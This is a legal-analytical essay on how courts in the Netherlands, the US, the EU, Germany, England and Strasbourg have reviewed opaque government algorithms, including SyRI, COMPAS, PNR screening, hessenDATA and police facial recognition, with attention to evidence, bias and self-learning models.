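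The court therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, but it left standing agencies' broader statutory power to exchange data to combat fraud. The claimants won because nobody could check the model, yet in paragraph 6.115 the court refused their request for the risk models from two of the projects. It said that such requests could be made through a separate procedure before the administrative courts, and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the state to hand over the model.

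### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

Secrecy blocked part of the review. The court could not assess accuracy or bias, and it ruled against the state for that reason. It held missing information about safeguards against the state, but held missing information about alternatives against the claimants. Missing information about results made no difference. The court also could not verify what kind of software SyRI was, but in paragraph 6.51 it relied on what ministers had told parliament and accepted as a factual assumption that the government was not using deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers.

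Part of this pattern has a legal explanation. Judges can see from a statute's text that it requires no independent review. Whether a country should catch fraud at the application stage or later is a policy question, and the court allowed the state a margin of appreciation on it. That margin explains why the court was cautious about overruling the state's choice, but not why campaigners should have to supply the facts. The agencies that process applications are the most likely to know how much fraud stricter application checks would prevent.

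Claimants in a similar case would therefore do better to attack the safeguards than to ask whether the system works. A government could respond by adding safeguards without ever measuring how much fraud the system finds. Appelman and colleagues made a related criticism, arguing that transparency is largely a precondition for the more substantial question of whether it is justified to profile and investigate people in this way. The court did not reach that question, so the judgment does not show whether it would have accepted SyRI, with all 17 categories of data, if the state had published everything.

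### What the ruling supports

In paragraph 6.95, the court held that the legislation failed because it came without insight into the indicators and the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate" for that lack. This holding is narrower than a right to see the government's algorithm, since a state may be able to keep its model from the public if it provides enough other safeguards.

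The court did not say how much would be enough. Its criticisms suggest possible substitutes, such as advance review of each project by an independent body, a separate impact assessment for each project, and a duty to tell people about their risk reports. But the court considered all the defects together, so it is unclear which ones a government would have to fix. Advance review would be the most useful substitute if the reviewers could run the model on test cases and stop a project. A committee that only read the agencies' descriptions would know little more than the court did.

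The assumption in paragraph 6.51 limits the ruling further. The court said that the legislation left room for self-learning systems but that none appeared to be in use. It was therefore reviewing what it took to be a hand-written list of indicators, and the judgment gives little guidance on a model that nobody can explain. A case summary published by the University of Antwerp calls SyRI a machine-learning algorithm that derived its risk factors from past cases, but the court made no such finding.

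### Would people game the system?

The state said it kept the model secret because citizens who knew how it worked could adjust their behaviour to it. The court recorded this reason and called the secrecy a deliberate choice, but did not rule on whether the reason was good. Human Rights Watch (2020) went further than the judgment when it reported that the court "was not persuaded" that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. If anything, the court's refusal to order disclosure helped the state on this point.

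The argument that disclosure would help people evade detection is plainly right for some indicators. Someone who buys and sells cars without declaring the income could learn that multiple vehicle registrations raise a person's risk score, register the cars in a cousin's name, and continue the fraud without triggering the indicator.

Keeping other indicators secret makes little sense. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Argos programme of Dutch broadcaster VPRO, uncovered lists of risk indicators from similar neighbourhood projects in the Netherlands. Residents could be flagged for being single mothers who had a baby while on welfare, or for having a partner who lived abroad. The projects also analysed age and gender. People can't change their age to avoid a fraud check, and very few would change their family life to do so. Keeping such indicators secret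 does little to stop cheats, but it prevents the public from objecting to the indicators most likely to be discriminatory.

The government should sometimes want people to adjust to the model. If people learn that agencies compare a single person's benefit with a couple's allowance, some will correct the false claim, and the fraud ends without an investigation. Others may give up the smaller payment to protect the larger one. The judgment mentions no evidence from the state about how many would do each.

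The University of Antwerp summary makes the best case for partial secrecy. It accepts that the authorities need to reveal some indicators to reduce discrimination, but argues that revealing all of them could help organised criminal groups, which it blames, without giving figures, for most social security fraud in the EU. Still, a professional gang would be likely to study a published model and exploit it. The Dutch inspectorate also had only one validated risk model at the time, so publishing the model from an old project could have exposed current projects. These arguments support withholding the exact points and the cut-off. They are weaker support for withholding every indicator, especially since the government had already given parliament several examples. They are also hard to reconcile with the government's use of the system only on residents of poor neighbourhoods.

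More importantly, the gaming argument is a reason not to publish the model, but it is no reason to hide it from a judge, an expert bound to confidentiality or the data protection authority, who are unlikely to use it to evade fraud detection. Confidential inspection has a drawback, because claimants can't answer evidence they haven't seen. But it would protect the state's interest in secrecy at least as well as courts protect most secrets, and it would let someone outside the government check the state's claims. Total secrecy therefore went further than the state's own reasoning required.

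### Two American cases on secret scores

US courts have faced the same problem under the constitutional guarantee of due process, and two of them reached different results within a year.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016), the defendant had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three measures. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated how the program weighted its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

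Loomis lost because the court reasoned that he could see his scores, check the 21 listed questions and answers about his record, and argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. But checking the answers couldn't show whether the program weighted them sensibly, and he couldn't see the weights. The court partly acknowledged this problem by limiting how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the company has kept the weighting secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Judges who read these warnings know to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it.

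The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS's use of gender without finding out how the tool used it. Because of the secrecy, the two sides disagreed on this. The state said that COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis said that it counted gender as a risk factor. The court still concluded that using gender made the tool more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it, over her dissent.

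Teachers did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Houston rated teachers with SAS software that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reported that the district couldn't see how SAS calculated the scores either. The district admitted that it never checked them and that mistakes could occur. It also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew was wrong, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

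Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. An appeal court had overturned their dismissals because their urine samples no longer existed and so could not be retested. The teachers likewise had no way to verify their scores. Even their expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce them. The district objected that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed but said the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The court in The Hague reached much the same solution three years later.

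The main difference from *Loomis* is how much depended on the score. The sentencing judge in Wisconsin said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas Houston had made low scores an official ground for not renewing a contract. It also mattered whether the person being scored could check the inputs. Loomis knew his own criminal record, but a teacher's score depended on the test results of students across the state. These distinctions are reasonable, though the first is easy to exploit, because an authority can always say a score was only one factor, and a judge who is sure the score had no influence may be mistaken.

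Houston's teachers won only on procedure, and only provisionally, since Smith was deciding whether their claim could go to trial. He rejected their separate claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores bore some relation to effectiveness. As in the SyRI case, the authority did not have to show that its system worked well. The district later settled and, according to the American Federation of Teachers, agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores while the teachers cannot independently test or challenge them.

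## Can a system that nobody can explain pass the test? Courts on self-learning systems

SyRI, COMPAS and Houston's teacher scores were opaque because somebody kept them secret. Few judgments deal with systems that even full disclosure would not explain. The most important are two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, on airline bookings and on communications data, and one by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, on police databases. In all three cases the court was reviewing legislation, so its remarks on self-learning systems concern what the law would allow, not how a real system had performed.

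### Screening air passengers

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data on every flight between the EU and the rest of the world to a police unit in the member state where the plane lands or takes off. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on it in *Ligue des droits humains* on 21 June 2022. Taken together, the booking data can reveal a passenger's relationships, finances, diet or state of health (paragraph 100).

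Software first screens each booking against databases of wanted people and "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles of suspicious travel. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quoted the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought the ticket at the last moment with cash. If the software reports a hit, an official reviews it and decides whether the authorities need to act (paragraph 177).

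In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the software's matches found that it had been mistaken about at least five out of six of the people it identified (paragraph 106). The Commission's figure covers database matches and profile matches together, so it does not give the error rate of the profiles alone. It also depends on the officials' reviews being correct. It does not show how many of the people whose matches officials confirmed had done anything wrong, or how many offenders the software missed.

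The CJEU nevertheless found that the errors limited the system's suitability but did not remove it, because the screening had already identified some passengers who presented a risk (paragraph 123). It said that suitability "essentially depends" on officials catching the errors afterwards (paragraph 124). The CJEU required more evidence than the court in the SyRI case did, but its standard was still low. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula objected in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the CJEU never said how many false positives would be too many.

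They also thought it had ignored a basic statistical problem, although somebody raised it at the hearing. When offenders are very rare, even accurate software will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million passengers are serious offenders, and the software catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The software would find 990 offenders and flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for every offender it caught.

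### Why the criteria had to be fixed in advance

The CJEU dealt with learned systems in two paragraphs. In paragraph 194, it held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

In paragraph 195, the court added that because of the way artificial intelligence works, "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a hit. An official's review would then serve no purpose, and neither would monitoring whether the screening was lawful. The passenger might also lose the right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, especially the chance to argue that the result was discriminatory.

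A legislature could change the rule in paragraph 194 by deleting one word from the directive. The argument in paragraph 195 is harder to avoid because it rests on Article 47 of the Charter, and a directive has to comply with the Charter.

The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading strict conditions into it. The criteria may not disadvantage an ethnic or religious group even indirectly (paragraph 197). They must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances (paragraph 200), and the units must review them regularly to reduce false positives (paragraph 201). Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, but the authority need not show them the criteria at that point (paragraph 210). If they sue, the judge and, unless state security is at risk, the passengers must be able to examine the criteria and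 how the programs apply them (paragraph 211).

That is far more access than anyone had in the SyRI case. But it's hard to see how it would work for a neural network, because the judge could not work out the grounds for the hit from the network's numbers.

### Reliable models for communications data

Some of these conditions come from *La Quadrature du Net*, a French case that the CJEU decided on 6 October 2020. It partly concerned automated analysis of traffic and location data, which record who communicated with whom, when and from where. A state may analyse all users' data in this way only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a strictly limited period (paragraphs 177 and 178). A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the decision to start the analysis (paragraph 179).

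The models must be "specific and reliable", so that they pick out people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of taking part in terrorism (paragraph 180). A person must re-examine every hit before the authorities take any measure against someone. The authorities should also regularly re-examine the models and databases to make sure they are reliable and up to date (paragraph 182).

This standard is less of an obstacle to neural networks than the later argument about opacity, because an authority could meet it with test results. Its weakness is that the CJEU set no numerical threshold, and less than two years later the court accepted a screening system in which five out of six hits were wrong.

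The CJEU's demand that authorities regularly update their models also helps to explain its objection to self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains*. These systems update themselves, and the court objected to updates that nobody had reviewed.

### The German scale

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data platform made by the US company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It links police records previously kept in separate systems. Hesse's police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes. The records also covered witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that none of these people was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone who appeared in the case files was involved. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's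 but never used it.

In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held both laws unconstitutional. The judges accepted in two sentences that the analysis was suitable and that no less intrusive means would work as well (paragraph 53). The laws failed at the fair balance stage, which German lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense.

For that stage, the court assessed how seriously different kinds of analysis interfere with rights. Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court’s 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, summed up its treatment of algorithms as a scale from simple search through high complexity to machine learning. In a simple search, an officer enters a name and the software finds matching entries. The interference is more serious if the software looks for statistical patterns without starting from a particular suspect,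 or rates how dangerous someone is.

Complexity makes the interference worse because complex algorithms are hard to scrutinise. If people cannot find and correct an algorithm's errors, neither the person affected nor the supervisors can control what the police do with it (paragraph 90). The court was especially concerned about self-learning systems, which can create new profiles and move further and further from what people programmed. Police may use such systems only with "special procedural safeguards" (paragraph 100).

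The more serious the interference, the stronger the reason the police need. For the most intrusive analysis, they must have specific facts that point to a danger to life, liberty or something of similar importance (paragraphs 104 to 106). If a legislature wants to let them search before such a danger exists, it must limit the data and methods in the statute itself and expressly exclude self-learning systems (paragraph 121). Opacity therefore does not by itself make a system unlawful. The same self-learning system might be lawful against a specific terrorist threat but unlawful for routine crime prevention.

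The court reached these conclusions without examining how well hessenDATA worked. According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, an article from the Bavarian research institute bidt, Hesse did not use artificial intelligence, but its law was loose enough to permit it, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that police would use it. They held in paragraph 149 that the seriousness of an interference depends on what the law allows, regardless of what the police intend or what current technology can do. The court in the SyRI case had instead judged the software it assumed the government was using.

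The German approach is better for claimants, who can win without finding out what the software does. But a legislature could meet its requirements with a carefully drafted statute and then buy software that works badly. The judges said that complex software needs safeguards against its errors, which might include state monitoring of the software's development (paragraph 109). They did not decide what those safeguards should be, because the complainants had not made a sufficient case on that point (paragraph 48).

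### New police laws and new complaints

The court declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. Bäuerle (2026) reported in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that the judgment set off a wave of similar state and federal laws. He noted that the court had already reviewed security agencies' data powers in almost three dozen decisions, and had again asked for improvements without rejecting the method altogether.

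By September 2026, complainants had challenged two of the new laws before the Federal Constitutional Court. Hesse's rewritten provision drew a complaint within a year. Singelnstein, who had also represented complainants in the first case, filed it on 21 June 2024 on behalf of six people (Singelnstein 2024, *Verfassungsbeschwerde*).

Critics of the new laws have written more about the data than about the software. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, could not understand why legislatures make so little use of the court's advice on reducing the interference, particularly by limiting which data the police may include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argued that the laws are unconstitutional even before any analysis starts, because they let police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool. A court could accept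 either argument without addressing opacity.

Opacity may come up more directly if parliament extends the technology to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026) complained in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that these bills leave open how people will control the analysis and how those affected can get effective legal protection. Pfeffer (2026) pointed out in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the tools already tend to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, while the constitutional limits are in many respects unsettled.

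### Frozen models and models that keep changing

Once developers stop training a neural network, it applies the same numbers to every case until somebody installs a new version. Other models keep adjusting themselves while in use. Gerards explained that these models are attractive because they stay current, whereas a frozen model is like a snapshot that goes out of date as new data arrive. But it also becomes very easy to lose track of how they work.

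Lawyers disagree about whether *Ligue des droits humains* rules out frozen models too. Gerards called paragraph 194 ambiguous, and Thönnes and Vavoula thought its scope debatable. The wording supports a narrow ban, since a frozen model cannot change its criteria without human intervention. The CJEU was also following its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. According to Verfassungsblog (2022), he wanted to exclude at least some machine-learning systems for lack of transparency, so others may still be allowed.

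The argument about opacity in paragraph 195 is wider. It applies equally to a frozen network, because fixing the numbers doesn't make them any easier to interpret. The CJEU ran together two properties that a system can have separately:

| | People can follow how it works | Nobody can explain its results |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays the same in use** | A written checklist of suspicious bookings. Allowed. | A frozen neural network. Outside the wording of paragraph 194, but open to the objection in paragraph 195. |
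| **Changes itself in use** | A points system that resets its ten published weights every night. Barred by paragraph 194. | A neural network that keeps learning. Barred by paragraph 194 and open to the objection in paragraph 195. |

Freezing a model makes it much easier to test. An expert can rerun a disputed booking to confirm the hit, then change the route or payment method and see whether the hit disappears. The unit can also keep a copy of each version for the courts. If a model changes every night and nobody saves the old versions, the software that flagged a passenger may no longer exist by the time of the hearing. The passenger would then be no better off than the air traffic controllers whose urine samples had gone missing.

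Discrimination is harder to test for, although it was the CJEU's main example of what a passenger could not challenge. Testers could compare how often the model flags different groups, but the directive prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health (paragraph 120), so the police units lack the information this requires. Testers would have to build a separate test set, perhaps from volunteers or invented bookings, and persuade a court that the results apply to real passengers.

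Freezing the system also does not show why it produced a particular hit, and techniques for explaining models may not show this reliably either. How much this matters depends on what officials do with the hit. If it only prompts an official to look at a booking, and the official then finds independent grounds for suspicion, a judge can review those grounds. The CJEU required something close to this when it told the units not to pass on a hit unless their own review gives rise to a reasonable suspicion (paragraph 204). If the official has only the score, the judge has no grounds to review, and the passenger should win.

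A frozen and tested network that chooses which bookings officials look at could therefore plausibly comply, provided that a person approves each version and the courts can test it. A government that tried this would still risk a CJEU ruling that millions of learned numbers are not "criteria", or that nobody can show how they take account of exonerating circumstances.

A safer design would use machine learning only to suggest patterns. An official would decide whether each pattern makes sense and, if so, write it down as a fixed, readable rule. The rule might be less accurate than the network it came from, and the official would have to reject some patterns that seem to work. Gerards imagined software finding that terrorists tend to book late, search for information about planes and visit the airport toilet often. A court would probably want a better reason for such a rule than the correlation.

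It is unclear how German courts would classify a frozen network, which no longer learns but whose rule nobody programmed. The Federal Constitutional Court contrasted self-learning systems with ones whose functions people have "rigidly programmed into the software" (paragraph 101). The classification could decide a case, because a statute that permits searches before any specific danger exists must exclude self-learning systems, whereas for complex programmed software the legislature only has to provide protective rules.

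### Nobody can fully explain a hunch either

The comparison between learned systems and human decision-makers also applies at the border. A customs officer may suspect a passenger without knowing why, yet nobody proposes replacing customs officers with written checklists. Gerards supports part of the comparison. She thought it far from obvious that profiling by people would be more accurate or more transparent, and she warned that the patterns officials believe they see can be very stigmatising.

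The CJEU has no good answer to this, because it made suitability depend on the officials' review without asking how well they carry it out. Thönnes and Vavoula gave reasons to expect them to review badly. People tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, and they may be readier to accept those that match their own prejudices. Officials will also have thousands of false hits to get through. The police units ought to test their reviewers in the same way as their software, for example by giving them bookings for which the correct result is already known.

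Courts do not accept unexplained human judgment when it decides what happens to someone. In *Gillan*, the Strasbourg judges objected to searches based on a hunch. In a speech on automated decisions, Biltgen (2024), a judge at the CJEU, recalled an older case in which Spain had automatically refused family members of EU citizens because of an alert in a shared European database. The CJEU held that this was unlawful because there was no indication of the reason for the alert. The system did not use artificial intelligence. It was opaque because another state's officials had not passed on their reasons.

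A lawyer can also question an officer and compare the answer with the facts. The answer may be a rationalisation, but it commits the officer to an account that a judge can check. One officer can also deal with only so many people, a limit that a model does not have. The Federal Constitutional Court made a similar point about police records. The older rules on reusing them dated from a time when people did most of the work, which limited how much the police could find out.

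The comparison with human intuition is therefore most convincing for the first selection, when the alternative is an officer's hunch about which passengers to look at more closely. It is much less convincing once the authorities want to act against a person. Even for the first selection, an authority should have to show that its model finds more offenders than picking the same number of passengers at random, a method that anyone can explain.

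## Do courts test for less intrusive means? Early facial recognition cases

In the first cases on facial recognition, judges rarely compared the technology with less intrusive ways to find or identify a person. The comparison should be easy to make, because the alternatives are familiar. Officers can carry photographs or call at a suspect's last address, and a school can check cards at the gate. Courts in England, Strasbourg and Marseille all found against the authority, but less intrusive means helped to decide at most one of the cases.

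### What the High Court compared

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had used facial recognition to scan his face twice, on a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. Nobody could check because the force had deleted the footage, but the force accepted his account so that the courts could rule on the technology. Lawyers told the judges that no court anywhere had considered it before.

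Two judges heard the claim first. The High Court of Justice's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019) gives these results for the two days:

| | Queen Street, 21 December 2017 | Arms fair, 27 March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlists | 919 | 514 |
| Alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts | 2 | 0 |
| Arrests | 2 | 0 |

Officers did not intervene after one of the two false alerts on Queen Street, which implies that they approached the person flagged by the other. At the arms fair, the software recognised a woman who had made a hoax bomb report about the event a year earlier. An officer told the commander she was there, and the police took no further action.

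Both sides agreed that the police had a legitimate aim and that the cameras helped to achieve it, so the judges did not have to decide on suitability. They promised "a close standard of scrutiny" at the other two stages because the software processes sensitive data about members of the public.

On less intrusive means, the judges compared facial recognition with ordinary CCTV. One of the force's reasons for going to the arms fair was that the site had little camera coverage, and Bridges argued that extra cameras without face matching would have met that need. The judges answered, correctly, that CCTV cannot tell whether a person is on a watchlist, but this meant they were comparing facial recognition with a tool that could not do the job. The people of most interest that day were six who had been involved in trouble at the previous year's event. A few officers at the entrance with six photographs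 might have spotted them without scanning anyone else, although they could not have memorised the other 508 faces on the watchlist. Bridges does not seem to have proposed this, and, as in the SyRI case, the court considered only the alternative the claimant raised.

Bridges also objected that the police were not looking only for serious offenders. On Queen Street the lists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects. The judges called the objection misconceived, because a shorter list would have made no difference to Bridges. But false matches become more likely as a watchlist grows, so a list of 919 people exposed him to a greater risk than a list of one would have. Shortening the list was also the most obvious way to make the operation less intrusive, since the police could have kept the same van, cameras and software.

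The force had evidence that other methods had failed. During the trial, the cameras led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where existing methods had not located the person. Cardiff University researchers, who evaluated the system independently, warned that it was not a "silver bullet" but concluded that it could help police identify people they would otherwise miss. This is much more evidence than the Dutch state offered for SyRI. But the judges did not describe what officers had tried before using the cameras, or how serious the 37 cases were. According to the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), the written case that Bridges's lawyers filed on appeal, one of the two people arrested on Queen Street had breached a community order. Police may not have searched very hard for someone wanted for that.

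On the two days in dispute, 2 of 11 alerts were false, which was also better than usual. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, reviewed a year of deployments up to June 2018 and counted 290 alerts, of which 208 (about 72 per cent) were false. His figures appear in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The Cardiff researchers reported a big improvement after the supplier introduced a new algorithm, so the yearly figure may understate the later system's accuracy. Still, the High Court judges did not mention that figure when they assessed proportionality.

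The Data Protection Act 2018 offered a stricter version of the test, allowing police to process such data only if this is "strictly necessary". The High Court held that the force met this standard for the same reasons it found the cameras proportionate. The Information Commissioner made detailed submissions about strict necessity to the Court of Appeal, which would not consider them because they fell outside Bridges's grounds. His own lawyers made no submissions on less intrusive means. The appeal judges therefore didn't consider whether the police could have managed without the technology.

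### Why Bridges won on appeal

The three appeal judges reversed the High Court in August 2020 because they thought the force's rules were too loose about who could be put on a watchlist (the "who question") and where facial recognition could be used (the "where question").

The force's privacy assessment allowed a watchlist to include people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. A later assessment left this category out, which made the position less clear. The force's lawyer could not point to any document that limited where the cameras could be used. One document only recorded that the force had used them in settings from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges noted that no rule required the police to have reasonable grounds for thinking that someone on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

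A rule like that would partly serve the purpose of the less intrusive means stage, because it would stop police from scanning a street just in case someone on the watchlist passes by. But the Court of Appeal declined to design the force's policies. A force could probably satisfy the court with a clear, public rule that allowed a very long watchlist.

### Can small intrusions add up?

Bridges had already won on quality of law, so the appeal judges considered proportionality only because they had heard full argument on it. Their remarks on proportionality carry less authority than the rest of the judgment.

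Bridges's lawyers argued that the High Court had weighed the benefits of the cameras against the effect on one man, when it should have weighed them against the effect on everyone who walked past. The *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* gives averages of about 12,000 faces scanned and 0.88 arrests per deployment, or roughly one arrest for every 13,600 faces. The lawyers said most of the arrests were for relatively minor offences.

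The Court of Appeal gave two reasons for weighing only the effect on Bridges. First, he had complained about what the police did to him in two particular deployments. Judges might well consider the effect on everyone if a claimant challenged a general measure, such as a statute or a policy. Second, the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on him, and a negligible effect "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

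There is a good argument for this refusal. Rights protect individuals, and a court that added up tiny burdens could find a serious violation even though no individual had a serious complaint. If courts added up slight burdens on thousands of people, they would also have to add up slight benefits to millions, and a government could use that total to excuse a grave wrong to a single person.

But the courts did add up the benefits. The High Court counted the results of the whole trial, including all 37 disposals, and even the police time that the cameras might save in future. If judges total the benefits but assess the intrusion on each person separately, the benefits grow with every new camera while the intrusion stays negligible. No expansion could then be disproportionate, at least for people who walk past without a match.

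Bridges's lawyers similarly argued that if the police may scan 10,000 people to make one minor arrest, they may presumably scan a million to make a hundred. The example is weaker than it looks, because the number of scans per arrest is the same in both cases. It supports their point only if scanning a whole city does some harm that scanning one street does not.

Bridges said that people might stay away from protests if they expected the police to identify them, and he may well be right. One camera is unlikely to have much effect, but people who expect cameras at every protest may stop going. This harm depends on how widely the police use the technology, so a court will miss it if it considers only the fraction of a second it takes to scan one face. The Court of Appeal refused to consider what would happen if the police linked the country's CCTV network to the software, because that was hypothetical.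 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which judges a surveillance law by what it permits, would probably have considered it.

Elsewhere in the same judgment, the appeal judges listed four reasons why facial recognition needs tighter rules than ordinary police photography. One was that it processes the data of many people who are of no interest to the police. It's hard to see why the number of people affected should matter to how precise the rules must be but not to how much weight the intrusion is given.

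When the judges called the impact "negligible", they also left out the people whom the software wrongly matched. They considered only those in the same position as Bridges, whose data the system deleted at once. Edgell counted 208 false alerts in a year. Operators presumably dismissed many of them after looking at the pictures, but some led officers to approach the wrong person, which is a more serious interference than a scan. Even a judge who refuses to multiply a small impact by the number of people scanned should count these people, because each of them has a complaint of their own.

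The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has since taken a different view, though its guidelines do not bind English courts. The April 2023 guidelines describe biometric processing as a serious interference even if the police delete the data immediately after finding no match, and as more serious if the processing covers much of the population.

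The Court of Appeal's refusal to multiply the effect on Bridges by the number of people scanned is easiest to defend for his claim about two particular days. It is much harder to defend for the police force's continuing use of the cameras, which he also challenged. The court left room for a wider assessment of a general policy. The claimants in *Thompson and Carlo* challenged such a policy but did not argue proportionality.

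### The duty to look for bias

Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He complained that the force had never properly tried to find out whether its software was biased, but did not claim that it was.

His expert, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, explained that developers train such software on a large set of faces, and that the software may make more mistakes with groups that are poorly represented in the set. He could not say whether the force's software, NeoFace Watch, had this problem, because he had no access to the training data. The police apparently did not know what the data contained either. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, stated that the data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and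 a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact makeup was commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias.

The force relied on Edgell's review of its alerts:

| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Edgell saw no bias in these figures. He attributed a number of the women's false alerts mainly to two people whose features were so generic that the software kept matching them with others.

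The table can support opposite conclusions. An alert about a woman was more likely to be wrong than an alert about a man, but that might only mean that few wanted women walked past. If equal numbers of men and women passed the cameras, a woman was less likely than a man to set off a false alert, since women account for 84 of them and men for 124. Nobody can tell which comparison is fair without knowing how many women the cameras scanned. Similarly, white people accounted for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts, but the force did not know what share of the crowd was white.

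The system deleted the data of everyone who did not match. The appeal judges valued this deletion as a privacy safeguard, but it also meant that the police could not measure bias from ordinary use. They would have needed a separate test, for example with volunteers who agreed to let them keep the results.

The High Court had found "an air of unreality" in the complaint, since there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that this reasoning was backwards, because an authority that lacks relevant information must make reasonable efforts to obtain it and cannot leave that job to its supplier. Having an officer check each alert did not solve the problem, because people also misidentify strangers. The supplier's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but it did not excuse the force, which had never checked for bias itself or asked anyone independent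 to do so. Nor did it help the force that the system was still being trialled. The judges thought the police should, if anything, be especially keen to collect such information during a trial.

This part of the judgment required more evidence about the software than the courts' reasoning on suitability or less intrusive means did. It also makes the deployer bear the consequences of secrecy, because the deployer chose the supplier and could have insisted on access or testing before signing the contract.

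Jain thought the police needed at least basic statistics about the training data. Testing the system on different groups would arguably be better, because it measures their error rates directly. A balanced set of training faces doesn't guarantee that those rates are equal.

But the duty concerns only how an authority reaches its decision, so a force that investigates thoroughly may decide for itself how much weight to give the results, subject to the separate ban on discrimination. The judges did not say what kind of test would be good enough or how large a difference in error rates would be acceptable. They granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides agreed was enough.

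### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

The police in Cardiff admitted using facial recognition and put up notices about it, whereas in Moscow the state would not say whether it had used the technology.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whose prosecution for peaceful protest had caused a public outcry. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, a messaging service, and identified Glukhin within two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest. Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notifying the authorities, but not with a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the figure was such an object because it had a supporting prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles,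 then about 283 euros.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred that police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin. He said officers had told him the cameras recognised him, but he could not prove it because Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition or tell the person concerned. Nothing in the pictures revealed his name, yet the police had identified him very quickly, and their report did not explain how. When the judges asked specifically about facial recognition, the Russian government neither denied using it nor offered another explanation. It cited a decree on cameras that identify people in the underground, which the judges read as an implicit admission. They also noted a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, about many similar arrests.

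The Strasbourg court let the state's silence help the claimant, a more generous approach to missing evidence than in the SyRI case, where the court accepted the government's description of software it could not inspect. But Glukhin already had good circumstantial evidence. Someone who only suspected that a camera had recognised them would find it harder to prove their case.

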